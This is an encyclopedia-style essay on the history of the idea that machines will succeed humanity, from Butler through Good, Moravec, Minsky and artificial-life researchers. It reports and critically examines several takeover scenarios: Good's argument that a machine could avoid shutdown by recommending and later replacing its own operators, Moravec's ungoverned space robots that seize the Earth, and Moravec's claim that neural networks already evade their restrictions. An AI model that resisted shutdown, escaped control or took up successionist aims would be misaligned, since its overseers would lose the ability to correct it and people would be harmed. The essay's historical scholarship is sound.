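# Artificial Intelligence as a Successor to Humanity: The Debate Since the 1990s

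## The idea of machine successors before the 1990s

A successor to humanity is an intelligence that takes over the leading role humans now have on Earth, whether or not humans survive the change. Writers have treated machines as candidates for that role since the 1860s. A sustained debate began in the late 1980s, when roboticists such as Hans Moravec started to describe intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. The debate has become more pressing as AI systems have taken on work that used to need human minds. Some participants see a machine takeover as a catastrophe to prevent, while others would accept or even welcome it, a view now called successionism.

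The debate mixes three questions: whether machines could take over, whether they will, and whether it would be good if they did. A person can answer each differently. An engineer might believe that machines could run the world well, doubt that any government will ever let them, and think that a pity. The first question is mostly a matter of science and engineering. The second also depends on what people choose and how they compete. The third is a question of ethics, which a forecast cannot settle.

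Writers also run together several quite different outcomes under words like "takeover":

- Machines lead and humans live on, perhaps in comfort.
- Humans merge with machines, by altering their bodies or minds until the line between the two disappears.
- Humans fade out. Nothing kills them, but they dwindle or degenerate.
- Machines kill the humans.

"Replacement" is the narrower term for a succession in which humans die out, whether by fading away or being killed, or lose all say over the future, even if they are well cared for. Merging with machines is harder to classify because people disagree about whether the result would still be human.

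### Samuel Butler's evolving machines

In 1844 Benjamin Disraeli, later the British prime minister, had the narrator of his novel *Coningsby* wonder at the sight of "machines making machines" in Manchester. Charles Darwin published *The Origin of Species* in 1859, and *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) shows how soon readers combined his theory of evolution with the idea of machines making machines. Samuel Butler, a young English author living in New Zealand, did so in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed in June 1863 under the name Cellarius.

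Butler argued that machinery had gone from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* in a small fraction of the time that animals needed for comparable changes. He thought that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. The pocket watch, for example, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and if everyone came to carry a watch, he expected clocks to go extinct like the early reptiles. People also kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to become for machines what intellect had been for humans. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

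Butler expected the machines to be kind masters. Humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably live better than in their "present wild state". Machines would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build their young, so they would need humans as much as humans need livestock. This would hold only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, which he thought might happen, "inasmuch as man's interest lies in that direction". The letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. Butler added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

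Butler wrote that machines could take over and certainly would, and that people should stop them. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, because in the letter he also looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines". When reviewers took the later version in his novel *Erewhon* for a joke at Darwin's expense, he denied it.

Butler's evolutionary argument has a weakness. People select machines for usefulness, which is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, and breeders tend to get animals that suit them. Butler therefore also needed to claim that people want increasingly independent machines. He had a fair case, since an engine that runs unattended saves wages, but this is an economic claim that does not follow from biology.

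Butler kept changing his mind about the outcome. In a second letter to The Press, *Lucubratio Ebria* (1865), he treated machines as extensions of the human body that would improve the species. By *Erewhon* (1872), as Taylor and Dorin recount, he feared that machines were living as parasites on people's taste for material comfort, and that by making everyone equally capable they would remove the pressure that kept human bodies strong. He had by then considered that humans might live on, merge with machines, or fade out. He had also answered the objection that no machine gives birth to another of its kind by pointing out that bees help clover reproduce, and that machines as a group already made most machines.

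The economist Alfred Marshall took up the theme around 1867, when he sketched a learning robot with a brain of wheels and bands. He supposed that it might build slightly varied copies of itself, the fittest of which would find fuel most easily and last longest. George Eliot wrote a dialogue on machine evolution in 1879. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", the robots revolt and kill their makers, whose only leverage is the secret formula the robots need to make more of themselves. In John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932), humans and machines live together in peace until invaders from another solar system wipe out the humans. The last two people console themselves that the machines will carry on.

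Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, so their survey may miss other traditions. Most authors they surveyed regarded the evolution of ever cleverer machines as inevitable, and only Čapek paid much attention to the possibility that people might control how robots reproduce. Butler and J. D. Bernal thought control would probably require giving up technology altogether.

### Bernal and the altered human

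Bernal, a pioneer in working out the structure of crystals, presented his version of humanity's successor as a forecast. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the successor starts out human. Bernal reasoned that civilized people live increasingly by their minds, and that the body supports this kind of life wastefully because the limbs are "mere parasites" that use nine-tenths of the energy in food. Surgery would eventually remove most of the body. After sixty to a hundred and twenty years of ordinary life, spent on dancing, poetry and love, a person would have an operation and become a brain in a short cylinder, fed by an artificial heart and lungs and wired to whatever sense organs and tools the work required.

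Bernal thought that brains wired to machines could also be wired to each other, and he expected groups of them to fuix into compound minds that would outlive their members. Synthetic parts would gradually replace living cells. The biological inheritance of mankind would "dwindle, and in the end disappear", and a new life would follow that "conserves none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old". He assumed that people would keep artificial life made from scratch as a servant and would not let it evolve freely outside experiments.

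Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring". He doubted that everyone would take part. He thought the most likely pioneers were scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the population, and that once they had altered their bodies a real barrier would separate them from everyone else. Science's need to recruit talent from the whole population and scientists' sense of being ordinary members of humanity held the split back, but he thought both would weaken with time. After a split, the altered humans might be "obliged in self-defense to reduce the numbers of the others", or they might move into space and leave the Earth as a "human zoo" run so well that nobody inside would notice.

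That makes merging a much less comfortable alternative than it first looks. In Bernal's forecast some people merge and the rest die or live on as exhibits, so three of the four outcomes happen at once to different groups. His case for calling the change a continuation of humanity also depends entirely on the word "spirit", which he never defines. A reader who thinks that human bodies and ordinary human lives are part of what matters will regard the change Bernal called growth as extinction.

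### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

Butler's machines needed people to build their offspring, but in the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann showed that machines could, in principle, build their own. He accepted that a simple machine can only make things less complicated than itself, because it has to contain the plans for its product as well as the tools to make it. Each generation of such machines would therefore be simpler than the one before. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI (lukeprog, 2012), quotes von Neumann's 1949 view that there is a "critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". Above that size, a machine could make others more complex than itself, and the process could become "explosive".

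Taylor and Dorin explain the design in *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of their book on the history of self-reproducing machines. It has three working parts and a tape that carries a coded description:

- A builder reads the description of any machine and constructs that machine.
- A copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
- A controller runs the builder, then the copier, and puts the new tape into the new machine.

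U is the three parts together, and d(U) is the tape that describes them. Given d(U), the builder makes a second U, the copier makes a second d(U), and the controller joins them. The result is U with d(U), the same as at the start. A complete description of the machine would seem to need a description of the description, and so on in an infinite regress. Using the tape twice avoids this, because the builder follows it as instructions and the copier copies it without interpreting it, so d(U) never has to describe itself.

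The design also allows for evolution. If the machine includes another device D, so that the tape reads d(U + D), its offspring will have D as well. A chance change in the part of the tape that describes D produces an altered device, and the altered machine still reproduces and passes the change on. Von Neumann wanted this because he was looking for a way to get machines complex enough to solve hard scientific problems.

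Von Neumann first imagined a self-reproducing machine made of physical parts. According to Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he seems to have found this version mathematically inelegant and moved to a grid of cells, each in one of a small number of states. He never finished the full design, which Arthur Burks completed and published as von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). One machine with its tape would fill roughly 200,000 cells, and no one got even a simplified version running until 1995.

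The proof answers only part of the "could" question. Taylor and Dorin point out that the design makes no provision for energy and that a machine built to it could not repair damage. The proof also has nothing to do with intelligence, since a machine can copy itself perfectly without being intelligent.

Copying with errors does not guarantee progress either. The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli experimented with numbers that copied themselves along a strip of squares and sometimes mutated, and complained that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". In 1953, on the computer at von Neumann's institute in Princeton, he tried a rule under which each number needed a neighbour's help to reproduce. The numbers formed cooperating clusters, which competed and evolved. Later clusters improved at a simple board game, though not in every run. Researchers returned to this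 kind of software in the 1980s with far better computers.

### Turing and Good on machines that outthink people

Alan Turing had laid the theoretical foundations of computing in the 1930s. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, Turing (1951) supposed that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded, in a line lukeprog quotes, that "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", and cited *Erewhon* as his model. This is more a remark than an argument, because Turing gives reasons why machines would think better than people but doesn't explain why that would put them in charge.

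In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good observed that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow, ending in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described how to get there. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

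The version that later writers quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Laid out in steps, with the unstated ones filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. People can build such a machine.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
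4. So the machine could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
5. Each better machine is also a better designer, and the gains do not run out early.
6. So there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
7. After the first ultraintelligent machine, people therefore never have to invent anything again, on the condition that it is "docile enough" to explain to them how they can control it.

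Step 2 is an empirical claim, which Good defended against an objection from B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on television that nobody would bother to build a machine as clever as a man when there is an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that, if one could be built at all, doubling the cost would produce ultraintelligence. He gave little support for this guess about how ability scales with expense. In 1962 he had noted that it could fail if a brain above a certain size had organizational problems it could not overcome and became "mentally unbalanced", as companies and countries can. He judged it "odds on" that machines had no such limit.

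Step 4 is stronger than it looks. If the first machine is the best that human designers can do, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can improve on itself at least once. Step 5 doesn't follow, because the improvements may shrink. If each new generation adds only half as much ability as the one before, the machines keep improving forever, yet the total gain never exceeds twice the first step. A runaway needs each improvement to make the next one about as large or larger, and nothing in the definition of ultraintelligence ensures that. The word "unquestionably" makes this unstated premise easy to miss. Still, a process that levels off could do so far above human ability, which is all the second half of step 6 requires.

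Good also considered a selfish machine that refuses to design its own replacement. He answered that it could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment. His 1965 paper did not explain how to make a machine docile, though the whole benefit depends on it. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and a few pages later acknowledged that "the human race will become redundant". He put the machine's worth at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain". Good now called its arrival within the twentieth century "more probable than not", but it did not arrive by then.

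### Control and rivalry after 1965

Good returned to the question of control in 1970, in passages that lukeprog reproduces. Some people had proposed that operators stay ready to switch the machine off. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He thought safety had to depend on the machine's motivations. His argument begins to fill the gap in Turing's remark, since it describes how a machine that thinks better than people could gain control by giving advice they choose to follow. The argument holds only if the machine has some reason to resist being switched off, which Good took for granted.

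In 1966, a writer named Cade gave a different reason to expect a handover. Cade argued that a country that let a superior machine direct its policy would outdo its rivals, while a country that restricted the machine's information would lose the advantage of having one. Each major power would then have to choose between surrendering control to its own machine and submitting to a nation that had already done so. In this account, competition between humans drives the handover, so the machines need no ambitions of their own. The argument assumes that the machine's advice would be far better than what ministers and their staffs could produce with weaker computers, and that rival states could not agree to hold back.

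Good was also one of the few in this period to ask what a world without people would be worth. If machines took over and humans became "redundant and ultimately extinct", he wrote in 1970, machine society might go on being complex and interesting with "no one there to be interested". He gave such a "zombie world" a value of zero. He thought it preferable to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in pomp, because he judged the value of those societies to be negative. This ranking depends on how he weighed misery, and it does not cover human societies whose value is above zero. It also applies only if the machines feel nothing, and in 1962 Good had written that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain.

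## Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky: robots as humanity's children, 1988–1999

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed with Good that machines would make the human race redundant. In two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), he argued that people should feel about this roughly as parents feel when their children outgrow them. In a 1987 essay, which Wright (2026) quotes in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, he already looked forward to machines that people could be proud of "when they refer to themselves as our descendants".

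Moravec knew how poorly robots worked. He told Charles Platt in *Superhumanism* (*Wired*, 1995) that he had spent most of the 1970s trying to get a robot across a room. By 1979 he had one that reached its goal three times out of four, but it took five hours to travel 90 feet.

### Culture as the inheritance

Moravec's argument depends on what one generation hands to the next. For most of the history of life this was genes, but humans also hand on culture, meaning everything they have to learn, whether it is stored in brains, books or computers. In *Mind Children* he argued that culture had overtaken genes as the main thing people inherit because it changes so much faster. In an essay for the science website Edge, he wrote that the largest nervous systems on Earth had doubled in mass about every 15 million years since the Cambrian period, while human gadgets were growing more complex about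 ten million times as fast.

Moravec then argued that human bodies are poorly suited to carrying culture. He told Platt that people need years of unnatural training before they can do science, and that soon after they start to figure things out, their brains deteriorate and they die. A robot that learned a skill could send it to other robots as easily as people send a program over a network. Once machines could maintain and improve themselves, culture could pass between them without human bodies. Moravec concluded that such machines would be humanity's descendants, because they would carry on the culture humans had been handing down.

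That conclusion also assumes that descent consists in passing on information. Moravec said so explicitly, telling Platt that technological progress "really is evolution" because both are "the selection and growth of information". But people who care about their descendants usually care about more than what those descendants know. An invading army that took over a country's libraries, laws and language would carry on its culture, but few of the country's dead would have called the soldiers their children. Moravec's figure for the speed of change compares the mass of nervous systems with the complexity of gadgets, so it is evidence that machines improve quickly, but not of what they inherit.

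### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec blamed the slowness of his robots on their computers. His doctoral adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought the computers were too slow by a factor of millions, and he tried to measure the shortfall.

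Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understood fairly well what it computes. According to a draft chapter of *Robot*, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the retina checks about a million patches of the image for edges and movement about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second.

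The earlier book, *Mind Children*, has a lower figure because Moravec scaled up from the retina to the brain by number of neurons. He explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. To get dates, he plotted how fast the cost of computing had fallen and extended the curve.

| | *Mind Children* (1988) | *Robot* (1999) |
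| --- | --- | --- |
| Retina, operations per second | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Basis for scaling up | Number of neurons | Volume |
| Multiplier | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Whole brain, operations per second | 10 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Price of a computer that powerful | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected date | About 2020 or 2030 | About 2030 |

Moravec's predicted date depends little on the accuracy of his estimate of the brain's computing power. If computing power doubles every year, as he said it had in personal computers since the mid-1990s, a tenfold error moves the date by little more than three years, and a thousandfold error moves it by ten. Between the two books he raised the estimate tenfold and cut the price of the target machine tenfold, but the date barely changed because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

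The forecast depends much more on the assumption that someone will find the right programs once the hardware exists. Moravec didn't think this required great leaps of insight. He expected a growing robot industry to improve its products step by step, as evolution improved animals, using trial and error where insight failed, while the market selected which robots were worth developing further. In the abstract of *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he compared industrial machinery without computers to single-celled organisms and the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates, and expected the senses and movement of reptiles to be possible within the decade.

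The British mathematician Roger Penrose doubted the extrapolation when he reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He granted that the case "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one" for a reader who already believed that thinking is computation, but he thought scientists knew too little about what the parts of the brain do. This is a fair objection. Moravec could count the retina's operations because he knew what the retina does, but tissue that stores memories or makes plans might need far more or far less computing per cubic centimetre.

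Penrose also disliked the word "equivalence". Moravec rated the robots of the 1980s as equal to spiders, but a general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider's nervous system does could also do huge calculations that no spider can. By the same reasoning, a machine would be far ahead of humans at many things by the time it matched them at the rest. This weakens the idea that machines will draw level with humans on a single date. It weakens the idea of succession less, since machines could take over much of the world's work before matching people at everything.

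Moravec's earlier forecasts had also been wrong. He told Platt that in the 1970s he had thought an array of cheap microcomputers might reach human level by the mid-1980s, and that around 1978 he postponed the date by twenty years and assumed a supercomputer would be needed. According to his 2004 account, the early forecasts depended on someone funding an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, or later of the weapons laboratories, and nobody did. The method in his books was better because it required only that ordinary computers keep getting cheaper.

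### How the children would leave home

Moravec gave Platt a schedule for what robots would do with this power. Around 2010 they would repair cars and clean bathrooms. By 2020 they would learn from experience, and by 2030 they would try out plans in an internal model of the world before acting. By around 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people. Companies would automate from the assembly line up to management, and governments would tax them and pay everyone a pension from birth.

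In Moravec's scenario, people lose control of the robots through a bankruptcy. Robots don't need air and can withstand radiation, so companies move some of their operations to the asteroids, where a small colony of robots can build everything it needs, including more robots. Then one company fails and leaves its research division in space with nobody in charge. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The machines compete for matter and sunlight, evolve far beyond the robots on Earth, and eventually want the planet for their own purposes. He did not think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He gave the whole projection a probability of at least 50 percent.

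In Cade's 1966 argument, governments handed power to machines to keep up with their rivals. Moravec's version is more believable in one way, since it requires only neglect rather than a deliberate transfer of power, but this also makes the ending look avoidable. A law could require companies to keep a means of shutting down their machines in space, for example, and governments might well enforce it before the machines became too clever.

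Moravec partly accepted this. He agreed with Platt that his system of robot companies was unstable, and said that crafting the machines and the laws that control them would be the most important thing humanity ever does. Yet in the same interview he compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. These two claims can't both be right. If good laws could keep the machines in check, people have a choice, and they need to know whether succession would be good before they choose.

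### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec also had a plan for people who did not want to be left behind. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), he presented it as a solution to the "annoying certainty" that machines would overtake humans in every area. The plan is a form of mind uploading, the proposed copying of a person's mind into a computer, and *Mind Children* has a similar version. It works like this:

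1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and scans a clump of about 100 neurons.
2. The surgeon writes a program that models the clump, and runs it on a nearby computer with the same inputs that the neurons receive.
3. Tiny relays allow the program to stand in for the clump. The patient presses and releases a button that works the relays, and should feel no difference.
4. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the clump.
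5. The surgeon repeats this with the neighbouring clumps until no brain is left, then disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new one.

The patient would stay awake throughout. Afterwards he or she could think a thousand times faster, travel by laser beam and keep backup copies in case of accidents.

Whether the patient survives depends on what a person is. If a person is a particular body, a view Moravec called body identity, then the surgeon has killed the patient and built an imitation. Moravec defended what he called pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He compared a person to a message. The sentence "I am not jelly" may appear in thousands of books, but it is still one message that survives until the last copy is gone.

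Moravec held that two copies of a person are the same person at the moment of copying and become two people as their experiences diverge. He accepted that killing one immediately would therefore destroy nobody, while killing one after a year would be murder. If people with a recent backup still feared death, he thought the cause would be instincts left over from a time when everyone existed only once.

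Suppose, though, that somebody wakes up after a scan and hears that the copy is doing well, so the original can be killed. Pattern identity implies that this person would lose only the few minutes since the scan. Many people in this position would feel that they were about to lose everything, and the comparison with a message does not show that they are wrong, because nothing matters to a message. The slow surgery avoids this situation, since there are never two patients at once. But Moravec thought that an instant copy was just as good, so on his view the slowness only makes the result easier to accept and does not affect whether the patient survives.

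Penrose found the surgery "horrific" and did not trust the button as a test. He argued that a patient might not notice the loss of a small part of the cortex, and that as the surgeon removed more of the brain, less of the patient would be left to notice anything, so awareness could fade away even as the patient passed every test.

The best reply is that an accurate program sends the remaining neurons the same signals that the clump did, so the parts of the brain that produce speech would work as before. A patient with hardly any awareness left would still insist that nothing had changed. To keep his objection, Penrose would have to accept that people can be completely wrong about whether they are conscious, or deny that any program could imitate the clump accurately enough.

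He did deny it, because he believed the brain's activity includes something no computation can reproduce. He complained that Moravec had ignored both this view and one he associated with the philosopher John Searle. Searle thought a computer could in principle simulate a brain, and even control a robot as a human would, without being conscious.

If Searle is right, machines that feel nothing could take over the planet, much like in Good's zombie world. According to Penrose, computers will never achieve "genuine understanding", and humans will always have to guide them. His prediction is hard to test, because a sceptic can always accept that a machine performs well but deny that its understanding is genuine.

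Moravec answered Searle in a 1999 letter to The New York Times, *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"*. Searle had imagined a man who holds an intelligent conversation by following written rules, without understanding a word. Moravec replied that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce each second of conversation. Nobody can picture work on that scale, which is a good reason to distrust one's intuitions about the man, but it doesn't establish that the whole process understands anything.

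Even if Moravec is right about minds, by his own account uploaded people would eventually lose the pattern that made each of them a particular person. He expected them to trade memories and skills until they remembered mostly other people's experiences and "larger, communal egos" replaced individuals. *Uploading*, a hostile essay by Filiss, quotes Moravec's 1993 remark that the resulting kind of mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human". So uploading might let humans take part in the succession, but only for a while.

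### Minsky's children

Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reached a similar position by starting from ill health and old age. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), an essay for *Scientific American*, he answered, "Yes, but they will be our children". He argued that people who want longer lives would replace worn-out parts of their bodies. To gain more wisdom, they would then augment their brains and eventually replace them altogether using nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules. Like Moravec, Minsky wrote of "mind children", which might think a million times faster than people do.

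The word "children" is easier to accept in Minsky's version, because the patient asks for each change. Bernal's brains in cylinders had come about in much the same way. But agreeing to a new hip at seventy does not commit anyone to a world without unaltered humans, and people who refused the later operations would still have to live alongside those who accepted them.

Minsky was blunter in person. The science journalist John Horgan spent a day with him in May 1993 and described it in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (2026). Minsky told him that people would soon create machines that surpass them as scientists. When Horgan said that this would be machine science, not human science, Minsky replied, "You're a racist, in other words." Horgan looked for signs of irony and found none. Minsky went on to call humans "dressed up chimpanzees" and said that the important thing was to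 grow, not to remain "in our own present stupid state".

A former associate had warned Horgan not to use Minsky's outrageous remarks unless Minsky said them three times, so the charge of racism may not deserve much weight. A racist treats people worse because of their race, but Horgan had only said whose science it would be, not how anyone should treat machines. One can believe that machines deserve every consideration and still think that their discoveries are not one's own. Minsky's reply assumes that humans and their machines already belong to one group, which is the point in dispute.

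Later that day Minsky said he wanted to know how the cellist Yo-Yo Ma feels when he plays, but doubted that he ever could. He would need all of Ma's memories, and would then have become Ma and stopped being Minsky. This makes his earlier point harder to defend, because if a change that large ends a person, "growing" into a far greater mind might end one too.

### Whether a child with other values is an heir

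When Platt suggested that his machines would bring about humanity's demise, Moravec answered that the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. But children are human, and their parents die of old age whether or not they have children. In Moravec's forecast, the machines' arrival is why there are no further generations of humans.

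Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was Moravec's fiercest critic. According to Platt, he complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. In a 2026 interview, retold in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), Moravec remembered debating him in Germany before an audience clearly on Weizenbaum's side. Weizenbaum said they were basically talking about the genocide of biological humans, and Moravec recalled thinking that no species lasts for ever.

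That is true, but every person dies too, and nobody accepts this as an excuse for murder. Moravec had given Platt a better answer in 1995, when he said that nobody would impose the robots by force, because people would choose to buy a cleaning robot and later to upgrade it. This is a reasonable answer for the early stages, since genocide requires an intent to destroy a people, but it doesn't cover the later ones. Someone who buys a robot to clean the house has not agreed to whatever a bankrupt company's machines do decades later. When Platt asked about the rights of people who didn't want any of this, Moravec said that they would "get used to it".

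The comparison with children also suggests that the machines will share human values. As Platt explains it, the machines of the far future will have developed from programs that people wrote, as a child grows from its parents' DNA, so they should keep many human priorities. But in Moravec's forecast, the machines that take over are those that evolved in space without supervision. Competition would favour whatever helped a machine get matter and energy, and values that got in the way would tend to disappear, though some vestige of the original programs might remain.

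In Moravec's defence, human children drop their parents' values too. A Viking might be appalled by modern Norwegians, but they would still be his descendants. This reply has some force, but the Viking and the Norwegians have a great deal in common. They love their children, fear pain and enjoy company, and they owe much of this to the genes and bodies that Moravec expected machines to do without. A machine with none of these traits would still descend from humans historically, but calling it a child would not help us judge whether its existence was good, which would depend on what the machine was like.

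It is also unclear whether being the machines' parents would protect humans. Moravec thought the machines would be interested in people for the same reason people are interested in the origins of life on Earth. But such interest doesn't guarantee protection, since biologists' fascination with early microbes hasn't led people to treat bacteria better. He also believed that superintelligent machines could bring back the dead by tracing every atomic event backwards in time, so that robots were "much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are". Penrose had already called the idea "a total misconception", because nobody could know the state of the world accurately enough to calculate its past, however powerful the computer. Penrose was right, and his objection removes one of the main comforts Moravec offered.

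### Moravec in 2026

A few years after *Robot* appeared, Moravec stopped publishing and giving talks, and for about two decades he turned down people who asked for his view of AI's progress. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, Gwern (2026), a pseudonymous writer on AI, reported that a journalist had obtained an interview in April 2026, apparently for *New York* magazine. Gwern drafted questions for the interview, including whether it was naive to expect a "swift and painless" takeover and whether people have the right to create a species that will dispose of them.

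According to 虎嗅网, Moravec, now 77, is retired in central Pennsylvania and spends much of the day talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power and starship design. He told a journalist that AI was broadly on the course he had predicted and that the rest would not take long.

Moravec admitted that he had made one large mistake in expecting engineers to build advanced AI out of modules designed for particular abilities, with people deciding every detail of the machines' motives. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which develop their abilities from data with little human guidance. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on such networks down the corridor from Moravec at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec had not taken them seriously. He thought they copied the form of the brain without anybody understanding it, like the bamboo control towers of a cargo cult. He was astonished that Hinton's ideas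 led to programs that could pass the Turing test.

In 1995 Moravec told Platt that a household robot would have its owner's best interests at heart "because that's how it's programmed". That assurance does not hold if nobody writes the motives of a neural network line by line, as Moravec himself later concluded. He said that people would have to make way for the machines in any case, and that the way neural networks already got around their restrictions suggested that controls would not work very well. He still expected machines to succeed humanity, but he had given up one of his main reasons for thinking they would be kind.

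He also told the interviewer that he no longer wanted to upload his mind and go with them, because it sounded uncomfortable and rather painful. Even in the 1990s, he had not expected to live long enough to do so.

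## Artificial life researchers on a new kind of organism, 1987–1997

While Moravec waited for faster computers for his robots, other researchers tried to start evolution inside computers. Christopher Langton, a computer scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, brought them together for a conference in 1987 and called their field artificial life, the study of human-made systems that behave like living ones. Every organism on Earth uses the same basic chemistry, so biologists have only one example of life to study and can't tell which features all life must have and which are accidents of this planet's history. Researchers might find out by building new examples.

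Langton thought that AI had concentrated on producing intelligent solutions and neglected how intelligent behaviour arises in nature. Artificial life could start from mechanisms that biologists already understood. Many researchers wanted only better models of biology, but Langton, in a 1986 paper quoted in Rennard's *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* (2004), hoped for models so lifelike that they would "become examples of life themselves". The belief that this is possible was called "strong" artificial life.

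In *Artificial Life*, Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, wrote that a new class of organisms would probably appear within fifty to a hundred years (Farmer and Belin, 1990). They were writing for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked the speakers where their work would lead in that time. People would design the first of these organisms, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. Farmer and Belin expected this to be the most significant event in history since humans emerged.

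### Testing a computer virus for life

Farmer and Belin doubted that any single property defines life, because mules are alive but can't reproduce, and crystals grow but aren't alive. Instead, they listed eight properties, treated life as a matter of degree, and applied the list to computer viruses, which in 1990 were usually prank programs spread on floppy disks.

| Property | Does a computer virus have it? |
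| --- | --- |
| It is a pattern that persists while its material changes | Yes, a pattern in memory or on a disk |
| It reproduces, or its relatives do | Yes, it copies itself to other computers |
| It stores a description of itself, as DNA does | Yes |
| It has a metabolism, which turns matter and energy into its own pattern | Yes, it borrows the computer's, as a biological virus borrows a cell's |
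| It responds to its surroundings | Yes, it detects changes in the computer and reacts |
| Its parts depend on each other, so it can die | Yes, erasing an instruction can kill it |
| It is stable under small disturbances | Partly, since it survives electrical noise but rarely a change to its program |
| Its lineage can evolve | Not by itself, since programmers make the new versions |

The virus had every property "except possibly the last two", which are connected because a lineage can evolve only if some of its members survive being slightly different from their parents. A random change to one instruction usually breaks an ordinary program. Farmer and Belin thought the central problem of their field was probably to make self-copying patterns robust enough to evolve towards greater complexity.

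Rennard points out that the list describes life on Earth without explaining why these properties belong together, which is a weakness in a field that set out to look beyond life on Earth. The weakness matters less for the question of succession. There the ability to evolve is the important property, because only evolution could turn a nuisance program spread by floppy disk into something nobody had designed. A program can also do damage without being fully alive. In 1988 one spread across the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, and brought computers at many universities to a standstill.

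### Organisms that edit their own design

Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to evolve much faster than natural ones because they would pass on traits acquired during their lives. Natural organisms pass on only their genes, and natural selection depends on useful mutations arising by chance. A giraffe that stretches its neck does not have longer-necked young, contrary to what the French naturalist Lamarck thought.

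Culture evolves roughly as Lamarck supposed species did. People can teach others what they have learned and deliberately look for improvements. Farmer and Belin credited culture with taking humans from the first languages to the Moon in perhaps fifty thousand years. But culture has barely changed the human brain, which limits how much culture anyone can absorb.

An artificial organism could escape that limit. Its design would be a file that it could read and change, so it could pass on what it had learned and build offspring that were better at learning. In Farmer and Belin's version of the story, the giraffe realizes that longer necks would be useful and engineers its young to have them. At first people would edit these files for commercial reasons, as carmakers already revise their blueprints. Later, more intelligent organisms would edit their own. Farmer and Belin expected evolution to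 speed up as much as it had when culture began.

This adds to Moravec's account of culture as an inheritance, because here the heirs can use what they inherit to improve themselves. It also runs into the same difficulty as Good's intelligence explosion, which is that an editor has to know which changes will help. Farmer and Belin explained that this is hard in biology because genes act together, so the effect of altering one is difficult to predict. Large programs have the same problem. A designer who can't predict the effect of a change has to try many versions and keep the ones that work, which is a faster form of natural selection.

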